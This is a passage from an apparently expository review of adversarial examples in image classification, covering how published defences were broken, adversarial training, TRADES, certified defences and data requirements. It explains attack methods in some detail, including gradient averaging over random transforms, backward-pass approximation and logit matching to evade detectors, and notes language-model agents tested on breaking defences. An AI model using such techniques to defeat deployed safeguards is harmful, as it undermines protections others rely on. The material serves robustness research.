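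Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and added a random border. Its inventors had dismissed an attack that covered many of these random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one by averaging gradients over many random resizings and borders, and accuracy fell to zero. PixelDefend used an image-generating model to shift each picture slightly towards a more typical one. Its inventors thought this computation was too long for anyone to get a gradient through it. Athalye and colleagues got around this by treating the step as if it left the picture unchanged when they worked backwards to compute the gradient.

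The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaced each MNIST digit with the closest one that a generator could produce. The attack worked on 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues also showed that some of the generator's own images fooled the classifier, so the defence would have failed completely if it had always found the closest match. It kept some accuracy only because its search for that match was imperfect.

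The two defences that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training, which the next section covers. One kept 47% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at half that budget, close to the 16% its inventors had claimed.

### Adversarial logit pairing

ImageNet was harder, and in March 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a defence for it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained a network on ordinary and adversarial images, and added a penalty whenever its raw scores (its "logits") for a photograph differed from its scores for the altered version. They reported the best results to date on ImageNet. With a budget of 16/255, and an attacker who had to produce one particular wrong label, they reported that the network kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

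Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the 27.9% accuracy to 0.6% with a standard attack. Kannan and colleagues' test code took 20 steps along the gradient by default, and raising that to 100 already lowered the accuracy a good deal. Engstrom and colleagues ran their attack for up to 1,000 steps, and it produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Plots of the network's error around test images showed a bumpier surface than that of an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded.

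The inventors accepted the result but replied that the 27.9% came from models they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues had attacked the public models, so strictly they refuted the method as published but not the exact number.

### Thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to break them

These failures changed how researchers tested defences. In 2017 almost no one who proposed a defence had tested it with an attack designed for it. By 2018 a third had, and by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the better tests had led to better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and, using only known techniques, showed that all thirteen were less robust than claimed.

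Many of the faults were mundane. One defence trained a group of networks to disagree with each other. Its original evaluation used a ten-step attack with a small perturbation budget of 0.01, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy to 26%, running it for 250 steps then cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

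Other inventors had attacked their defence with the wrong goal. In "The Odds are Odd", a detector added noise to an image and rejected it if the network's scores shifted too much. Standard attacks either stopped just across the border between two classes, where noise easily tips the answer back, or pushed on until the network was suspiciously confident. The detector caught both. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary photograph $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change to the image that would give it the same raw scores $z$ as that photograph, by minimising

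$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

A detector that uses only an image's scores cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary photograph with the same scores. After the attackers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, compared with the originally claimed detection rate of 71.4%.

One defence used a set of adversarially trained detectors, one per class. Tramèr and colleagues thought that its inventors had done everything right and expected it to hold. But the inventors had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. Only one of those detectors has to accept the image, so the attack wasted much of its perturbation budget. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other.

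"Circumvented" covers very different outcomes. A defence that mixed each image with random others before classifying it fell from about 57% accuracy under attack to 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network underneath already had 42.5%, so the mixing had added almost nothing. ME-Net, which deleted random pixels and reconstructed the picture, fell from 35% to 15% once the attackers averaged over 40 random draws. Without this preprocessing, the network still kept about 10%, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples. The attackers thought the training had taught it somewhat more robust features.

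Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the testing of defences with attacks tailored to them, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, covered four of the thirteen defences and only partly broke two of those four. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed that the new results were correct.

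### Two hopeful claims

Some researchers thought that physical conditions would protect image classifiers where the defences had not. In July 2017 a group led by Lu posted *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, a paper about self-driving cars. They argued that a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and that an altered sign which fools the network from one viewpoint will not fool it from most others.

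This claim was about the attacks of the time, and it was out of date by the end of the year. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled two standard object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, with patterns that kept working across video sequences. They also made physical objects that fooled the detectors. They called this surprising, because a detector has to find the object's outline and does so imprecisely, which ought to disrupt the pattern. However, the changes had to be large. Averaging over transformations, the technique that beat randomised defences, suits this problem well because a change of viewpoint is another random transformation of the image.

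A weaker version of the claim has lasted better. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that self-driving cars are harder to attack because their tracking software follows objects from frame to frame, though careful attacks still deceive the detectors. In 2023, researchers were still asking how much such attacks matter for a complete car (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). Yan and Yin (2025) still call adversarial examples a "huge risk" in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, but this is a judgement in a literature review rather than a count of accidents.

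The other hopeful claim came from Frosst, Sabour and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Their 2018 paper, *DARCCC*, used capsule networks, in which small groups of units represent an object and its pose. They trained such a network to redraw each image from the capsule of the class it had chosen. If the network mistook a shoe for a shirt, the redrawn picture would look like a shirt, and the system would raise an alarm because it differed so much from the original. An attacker who knew about the alarm could avoid it, but usually only by making the picture really look like the other class.

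Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, developed this into a proposal for ending the cycle of defences and attacks. They combined three detection mechanisms and asked people to label the images that got through. People often gave the same label as the network, and the group argued that such images were no longer adversarial. This is reasonable, because a defence has succeeded if an attacker has to draw a shirt to get the label "shirt".

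But the argument holds only if every undetected attack looks like its target, and Qin and colleagues claimed this only for many of them. The defence also relied on capsule networks, which Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, had found to be as easy to fool as ordinary networks when used without the alarm. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) then introduced an attack designed for them. The cycle of attacks and defences continued. By 2024 the approaches that specialists listed as having held up were adversarial training, proofs, and a method that averages over many noisy copies of an image, and the list did not include deflection.

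### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) revived the idea that a network is robust if attackers must draw something recognisable to fool it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, they adapted a network with ordinary ImageNet training to read each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and jitter. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, many of its inner layers still represent a dog, so they combined the inner layers' predictions.

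Their voting rule, CrossMax, borrows from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It shifts each layer's scores so that no layer can dominate just by giving larger scores, then shifts each class's scores in the same way, and gives each class its third-highest score among the layers (in the public code). An attacker who fools only one or two layers gains nothing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. This would have put the method level with the best CIFAR-10 models. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

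In November Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and a bug let each round change a pixel by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. After 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160/255. Fort found the mistake in December while trying to reproduce the result, and the attackers acknowledged it within days.

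In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under a correct attack. Fort also showed a lecture audience two altered images that had fooled the network, which labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Given a short list of labels, most of the audience agreed with the network. Fort concluded that the field may be counting some reasonable answers as errors, because it assumes that a change of 8/255 can never alter what a picture shows. Two images with a short list of labels are thin evidence for this, but the assumption is worth checking on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

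The corrected attack settled most of the dispute. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, joined by a second team that had been attacking the defence independently. The defence's public code had 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a plain gradient attack with 500 steps reduced this to 54%. They then computed the attack against a copy that took the simple average of the layers' scores, and the resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27%, and more steps, more random draws and a different measure of error lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

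The tests used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points. Fort's figure of more than 20% concerns a larger model that the attackers did not have, so it doesn't contradict theirs. Both are far below 48%, and Fort's is an upper bound from the inventor's own attack. Nobody in this exchange tested the version with adversarial training. The defence still has some robustness of its own, perhaps more than most. The exchange also showed that attacks need checking, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and measuring them with a separate program.

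Defences continued to fail in 2025. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of work on robustness testing, Talluri (2026) describes how Kassis and others attacked diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When both problems were corrected, the robustness collapsed, and a second group confirmed the result. Talluri also reports that Li and others found gradient masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, under some training settings.

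AI systems have begun to break defences. Talluri reports that Carlini and others tested language-model agents on this task in 2025. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but on only 13% of defences in their original, messier code. A stronger model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in their original code. Later agents can probably do better. If breaking a defence is now mostly a matter of applying known techniques patiently, as Tramèr and colleagues believed, it is a natural task to automate, even if no fixed program like AutoAttack can do it.

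### How many survived

The table lists eight defences, with the robust accuracy their inventors reported and the accuracy left after a direct attack. Every figure in the fourth column is an upper bound.

| Defence | Test | Claimed | Left | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
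| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255, chosen wrong label | 27.9% | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Keeping only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
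| Mixing with random images, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72% (62% with public code) | 11% | Zhang and colleagues |

Attackers tested 35 defences in the work counted here: distillation, the ten detectors, the nine ICLR papers, logit pairing, the thirteen defences of 2020 and Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Two were as robust as their inventors claimed, and both used adversarial training. No defence is counted twice, and the total leaves out the 35 papers that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack because four of them are also among the thirteen.

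The attackers chose which defences to attack, which affects some parts of the count more than others. Single cases such as logit pairing are weak evidence about the average defence, because researchers who fail to break a defence have little to publish. The ICLR set is much better evidence, because Athalye and colleagues took every paper that met their criteria, including the two they could not break. Tramèr and colleagues also reported on every defence they had picked, but they wanted each to illustrate a different idea, so their set left out plain adversarial training, which might have survived. All of these papers had passed peer review at competitive conferences, which suggests that the defences were, if anything, better than average.

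Carlini was also an author of every attack in the count except the one on logit pairing. A single skilled attacker could make defences look weaker than they would be against most opponents, but the inventors usually confirmed the results, and other groups independently broke "The Odds are Odd" and Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A defence that fails against an expert may still stop an attacker with less access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against attackers who could not see the parameters.

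By 2020, 32 defences other than adversarial training had been tested, and none had held up. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a success after $s$ successes in $n$ trials as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, gives the next such defence a 1 in 34 chance of holding up, or about 3%. Using only the seven in the ICLR set, where selection is least of a problem, gives 1 in 9, or 11%. The defences shared ideas and weaknesses, so they were not independent trials, and the true uncertainty is wider than the gap between the two numbers. Even so, the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in 2024 should have been considered unlikely to hold up when it appeared.

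## 2017 to 2019: adversarial training and certified defences

In June 2017, a group at MIT posted the better known of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break, and suggested that robust networks were close. A second group of researchers hoped to avoid the cycle of new defences and new attacks by proving, for each image, that no permitted attack could succeed.

### Training against the worst case

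Goodfellow's version of adversarial training had mixed adversarial examples into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the other end. They wrote down what a robust network would have to achieve and then looked for a way to train one. With $J(\theta,x,y)$ again for the error that a network with parameters $\theta$ makes on image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, the objective is

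$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the change to an image that raises the error most. The defender solves the outer problem, choosing the parameters that minimise this worst-case error on average. Statisticians had studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work around 1940. If training could bring the average worst-case error close to zero, hardly any image would have a version in its norm ball that fooled the classifier, so no attack could find many.

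Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back into the norm ball. For a CIFAR-10 training image, with the usual budget of 8/255, the procedure is:

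1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by 2/255 where the gradient is positive, and lower it by 2/255 where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds.

The network then takes one ordinary training step on the altered image instead of the original. The attack takes seven gradient computations per image and the training step takes one, so the whole run takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

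Training on the attacker's image might not reduce the worst-case error, because the worst image changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst image is also the gradient of the worst-case error, so following it downhill reduces that error. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not quite smooth and seven attack steps do not find the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the error fell steadily.

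Mądry and colleagues also tested how well the search worked by restarting it about 100,000 times from random points. The searches ended far apart but with almost the same error, and there were no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than projected gradient descent. If so, a network that resisted projected gradient descent would resist all gradient-based attacks.

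### What the networks scored

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, it had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under that attack.

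Adversarial training worked better with larger networks. Very small MNIST networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture to the same class, although they learned the ordinary task well enough. On CIFAR-10, a later version of the paper compares a standard network with one whose layers are ten times as wide. The wider network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4%, and its robust accuracy was 45.8%, against 43.7%. Mądry and colleagues argued that a border that keeps whole norm balls apart has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images at their centres, and that a small network cannot represent it.

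In the same comparison, the average loss on the adversarial images used in training fell from 1.11 for the standard network to 0.02 for the network ten times as wide, so the wide network had almost solved the problem for the images it trained on. It still failed on more than half of new adversarial images, and the extra width raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points.

Mądry and colleagues end the paper's introduction by writing that their findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach". They called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but believed that further work in the same direction, with larger networks, would lead to robust networks for that dataset. This is closer to a real prediction than anything in the earlier record because it specifies a dataset and a method, but it gives no date or target accuracy. After nine years of work in that direction, the best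 CIFAR-10 networks of 2026 keep about 73% accuracy under attack.

MNIST was weak evidence for the optimism. Nearly all of its pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two undoes any change of up to 0.3. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that this rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their network had learned to do much the same thing. This rounding also hid the gradient from attacks that used the L2 distance, and an attack that needed no gradient showed that the network was much less robust to L2 changes than it had seemed.

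In his slides for an army research workshop in September 2017, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow put a question mark after "Success on MNIST". The MIT group had invited anyone to break its MNIST network, and the best attack so far had caused 12% error. By December, in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017), Goodfellow asked researchers to "please quit caring about MNIST".

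### Why this defence kept its score

The CIFAR-10 network has lost less than two points of robust accuracy since 2017. Adversarial training alone does not explain this, because the robust accuracy of versions that use less computation collapsed.

Mądry and colleagues also trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. The network then scored 95.1% against one-step attacks, 90.3% on clean images and 0.0% against projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported higher accuracy under one-step attacks than on clean images, and called the effect label leaking. The one-step attack uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so simple and predictable that the network learns to infer the label from it.

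Tramèr and colleagues gave a more general explanation. A network trained against a one-step attack can succeed either by becoming robust or, more easily, by bending its error surface close to each image so that a single step goes the wrong way. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the error that a multi-step attack could find, compared with only 7% on a network with one-step adversarial training. Images made by attacking the adversarially trained network were weak even against other, undefended networks, so the training had weakened the attack itself.

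Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, which moved the image out of the region where the loss surface curved sharply. This raised the network's error rate under attack from 26.6% to 64.8%. The random step helped more than a second gradient step did, so the gradient near the image was less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

Projected gradient descent makes that escape much harder. It starts at a random point and recomputes its direction at every step, so the network would have to bend its surface throughout the norm ball to misdirect the attack. Mądry's network also had no added component, such as a rounding step or a random resizing, for a later attacker to go around. His team reported the score under the strongest attack they could run. Accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after 20. If they had reported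 only the one-step result, the defence would be on record as having later lost 12 points.

The conjecture about gradient attacks has held up well for this network and this budget, but it failed on MNIST under L2, where the learned thresholds made the gradient search unreliable.

### Taking it to ImageNet

ImageNet images have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and the dataset has 100 times as many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made the first serious attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet in 2016, using 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. Half of every batch consisted of adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Accuracy against one-step attacks at a budget of 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Against an attack with many steps, the network's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7%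 for an undefended one. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they guessed that much larger networks might be necessary.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to resist black-box attacks. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that were trained earlier and then frozen, so the network in training cannot weaken them. Their best ImageNet network mislabelled 20.2% of clean images and 27.0% under the worst black-box attack they tried, compared with 44.4% for an undefended network of the same design. Multi-step white-box attacks still beat the defended network.

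Google Brain then organised a public contest for the NIPS 2017 conference, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted 156 attack programs and 107 defences for the final round. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 new photographs, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and ran every defence on the resulting images. The attackers could not query the defences.

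The winning defence, which used a second network to clean images before classification, correctly classified 95.3% of the altered images on average, but 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked 24th by average score. The organisers concluded that high average accuracy under attack was possible, but that a determined adversary would still find errors.

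The ensemble network did much worse in the contest once attackers could study it. It won the first development round with a score of 95.3%, ahead of 69 other entries. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, and many teams built their defences on it while others attacked it directly. In the final round the unmodified network scored 77.3% on average and 1.9% in the worst case.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow were the first to apply Mądry's form of adversarial training to ImageNet, in a 2018 paper. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that it takes the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Their run used 53 graphics processors for about six days, and the network kept 3.9% accuracy against perturbations of up to 16/255. This seemed to show that the method did not scale, so in the same paper they proposed logit pairing, which failed within months.

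However, the implementation was more at fault than the method. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out in July 2018 that Mądry's objective contains no clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mixed them in. In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, using 30 attack steps for each (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*). Training a plain 152-layer network took 52 hours on 128 processors, and the network kept 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack at the same perturbation budget. Adding layers that smooth out noise inside the network raised this by 3.2 points. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) confirmed that robustness was highest with no clean images, 18.3 points above the baseline.

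The two runs used similar amounts of computation, about 320 processor-days in March and 280 (on faster processors) in December. Much of the apparent failure to scale was therefore due to details of how the models were trained.

The ImageNet scores also overstate how robust the defences were. The attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, drawn at random from 1,000 classes, which is much harder than producing just any wrong label. And a ten-step attack is weak. When Xie and colleagues ran 2,000 steps, their best network's accuracy dropped from 55.7% to 42.6%.

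### TRADES

Mądry's objective contains only altered images, so nothing in it directly rewards accuracy on the originals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and named the method TRADES. They split the errors under attack into two groups. Some images the network gets wrong even without an attack. The rest it gets right, but they lie within the budget of a border between classes. TRADES has one term for each group:

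$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ J(f(x),y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term trains the network to give the right answer on the original image. The second trains it to give the same answer throughout the norm ball, whether or not that answer is right. The number $\beta$ balances the two terms, and Zhang and colleagues used 6 for their main CIFAR-10 result.

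Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and an attacker can shift this to 60% and 40%. The first term of the loss is 0.11. The difference $D$ is 0.23, or 1.36 after multiplying by $\beta$. Training on this image therefore mostly pushes the network to give the same prediction with and without the attack. A designer who cares more about accuracy on unaltered photographs can lower $\beta$, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

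On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under a 20-step attack, though AutoAttack later reduced the second figure to about 53%. Compared with Mądry's network, it was a little over 2 points less accurate on clean images and about 9 points more accurate under attack. Many later methods build on TRADES, but it still misclassified nearly half the images under attack.

### Proofs from bounds

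In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang asked whether the arms race between defences and attacks could end. Unlike a measured robustness score, a proof would still hold when new attacks were developed.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, first posted in 2017) introduced the most influential early method. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating lower and upper bounds on the value each unit can take when the input is anywhere inside the norm ball. If the score for "cat" exceeds every other class's score even in the worst case these bounds allow, the network will classify every image in the ball as a cat.

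The difficulty comes from the bend in each unit. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a graph with such a corner is hard to optimise over. Wong and Kolter replaced the graph, over the range of possible inputs, with the triangle that encloses it, which is easy to handle. The triangle contains combinations of input and output that never occur. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, for example, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 when the input is 0, although the real output is 0. The proof remains valid because a network that is safe over the larger set is safe over the real one, but the method can fail to certify a network that is safe.

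Wong and Kolter computed the bound with a single backward pass through a network much like the original. This was fast enough to use in training, so they trained networks to have tight bounds. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, they proved that no attack could push the error above 5.8%. Raghunathan and colleagues used a different relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and proved a limit of 35% at the same budget.

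Those guarantees were real, but they covered only a third of the perturbation budget that Mądry and colleagues had used on MNIST. In their paper on logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues said they built on Mądry's defence because the proofs covered little compared with what adversarial training seemed to achieve. In slides from September 2017, Goodfellow had similarly complained that verification worked but was hard to scale. The slack in the triangles accumulates from layer to layer, so in a deep network that was not trained for tight bounds, the final bound proves nothing. Training for tight bounds restricts the network so much that it gets worse at recognising ordinary images.

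### Proofs from noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided the layers altogether in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs $f$ on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that $f$ gives the most frequent answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

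$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog", the bell-curve values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.125 \times 2.56 = 0.32$. If it labels 99% of them "cat", the radius rises to 0.58.

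The formula works because the attacker moves the centre of a cloud of noisy copies, and after a short move the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The worst $f$ for the defender has a flat border perpendicular to the attacker's path. Against that classifier, moving the image a distance $d$ lowers the share of copies labelled cat from $\Phi(1.28)$ to $\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d$ is $1.28\sigma$. Every other classifier with the same initial share does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size.

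Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a conservative lower bound by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that the certificate was wrong. The network also has to recognise very noisy images, and adding more noise allows larger certified radii but makes recognition less accurate.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a network that was 67% accurate without an attack. The best figure was 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. The paper noted that no other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

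### How far the proofs reach

Smoothing has since improved a good deal. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained image generator to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to a pretrained classifier. Without any further training, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at the same radius of 0.5.

Progress under the L-infinity measure has been slower. The 2019 network listed on RobustBench has 32% proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl et al., 2023) reported about 42% at the same budget, and published results were still near that level in 2025. The best proven accuracy is therefore 31 points below the best measured robust accuracy.

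The 71% and the 42% are hard to compare because each certificate holds only for its own measure and budget. In an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker limited to an L2 radius of 0.5 can change about one value in nine by a single step out of 255. Under the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, the attacker can change every value by four steps, which moves the image an L2 distance of up to 6.1, twelve times as far. Even with the heaviest noise that Cohen and colleagues used, the certified radius would be only 3.8 if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label.

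A proof about changes of up to 0.5 does not cover a rotated photograph, a sticker, or a change of 0.6. In the 2018 keynote, Goodfellow observed that the best results, proven or measured, came from optimising the quantity being tested.

*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can make a large but natural-looking change to an image, such as a smooth shift in colour and shading, that moves it well outside the certified ball and into the middle of a wrong class. The system then gives the wrong label and correctly certifies that no small change to the image would alter that label.

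## 2018 to 2020: the case for more data and larger models

Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on almost every image it had trained on but failed on more than half of the new ones. In ordinary machine learning, that pattern means a network has memorised its examples, and the usual remedy is more examples. From 2018, optimists could therefore argue that adversarial training worked and perhaps lacked only data and computing power, which was a better argument than the old hope for "something simple".

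Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) developed a theory of this idea in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They found the same gap between training and test images, about 50 points, in a CIFAR-10 network they trained, but only a small gap on MNIST. They then asked whether robust accuracy needs more examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the training method.

### Two Gaussians

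Their model problem has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown centre of the class $+1$, with entries of typical size 1, and $z$ is independent bell-curve noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions a single entry reveals almost nothing about the class.

If $d$ is 10,000 and $\sigma$ is 5, the sign of one entry points to the right class only about 58% of the time. But one labelled example of class $+1$ is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, because the classifier combines all 10,000 entries. It uses that example as its weights $w$ and labels each new example $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. For new examples of class $+1$, this score averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,500 either way, so fewer than one in 1,000 scores fall below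 zero.

Now suppose an attacker can change every entry by up to $\epsilon=0.25$. The weights are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4, so the attacker can lower the score by about $0.25 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 = 10{,}000$. This cancels the average score, so the classifier errs about half the time. The effects of the noise in the weights mostly cancel out on ordinary examples, but the attacker can choose each change so that they all lower the score, as in Goodfellow's linear explanation.

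Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker can lower the score by roughly $\epsilon\,(\sigma/\sqrt{n})\,d$. This has to stay below the average score, which is about $d$. So $n$ must be at least of the order of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, and since $\sigma^2$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$,

$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

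Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a simple Gaussian model of the data, $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ training examples are enough to learn a robust classifier, up to a constant factor. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the most an attacker can change each one. They also proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning method produces a classifier that is, on average, wrong nearly half the time under attack.

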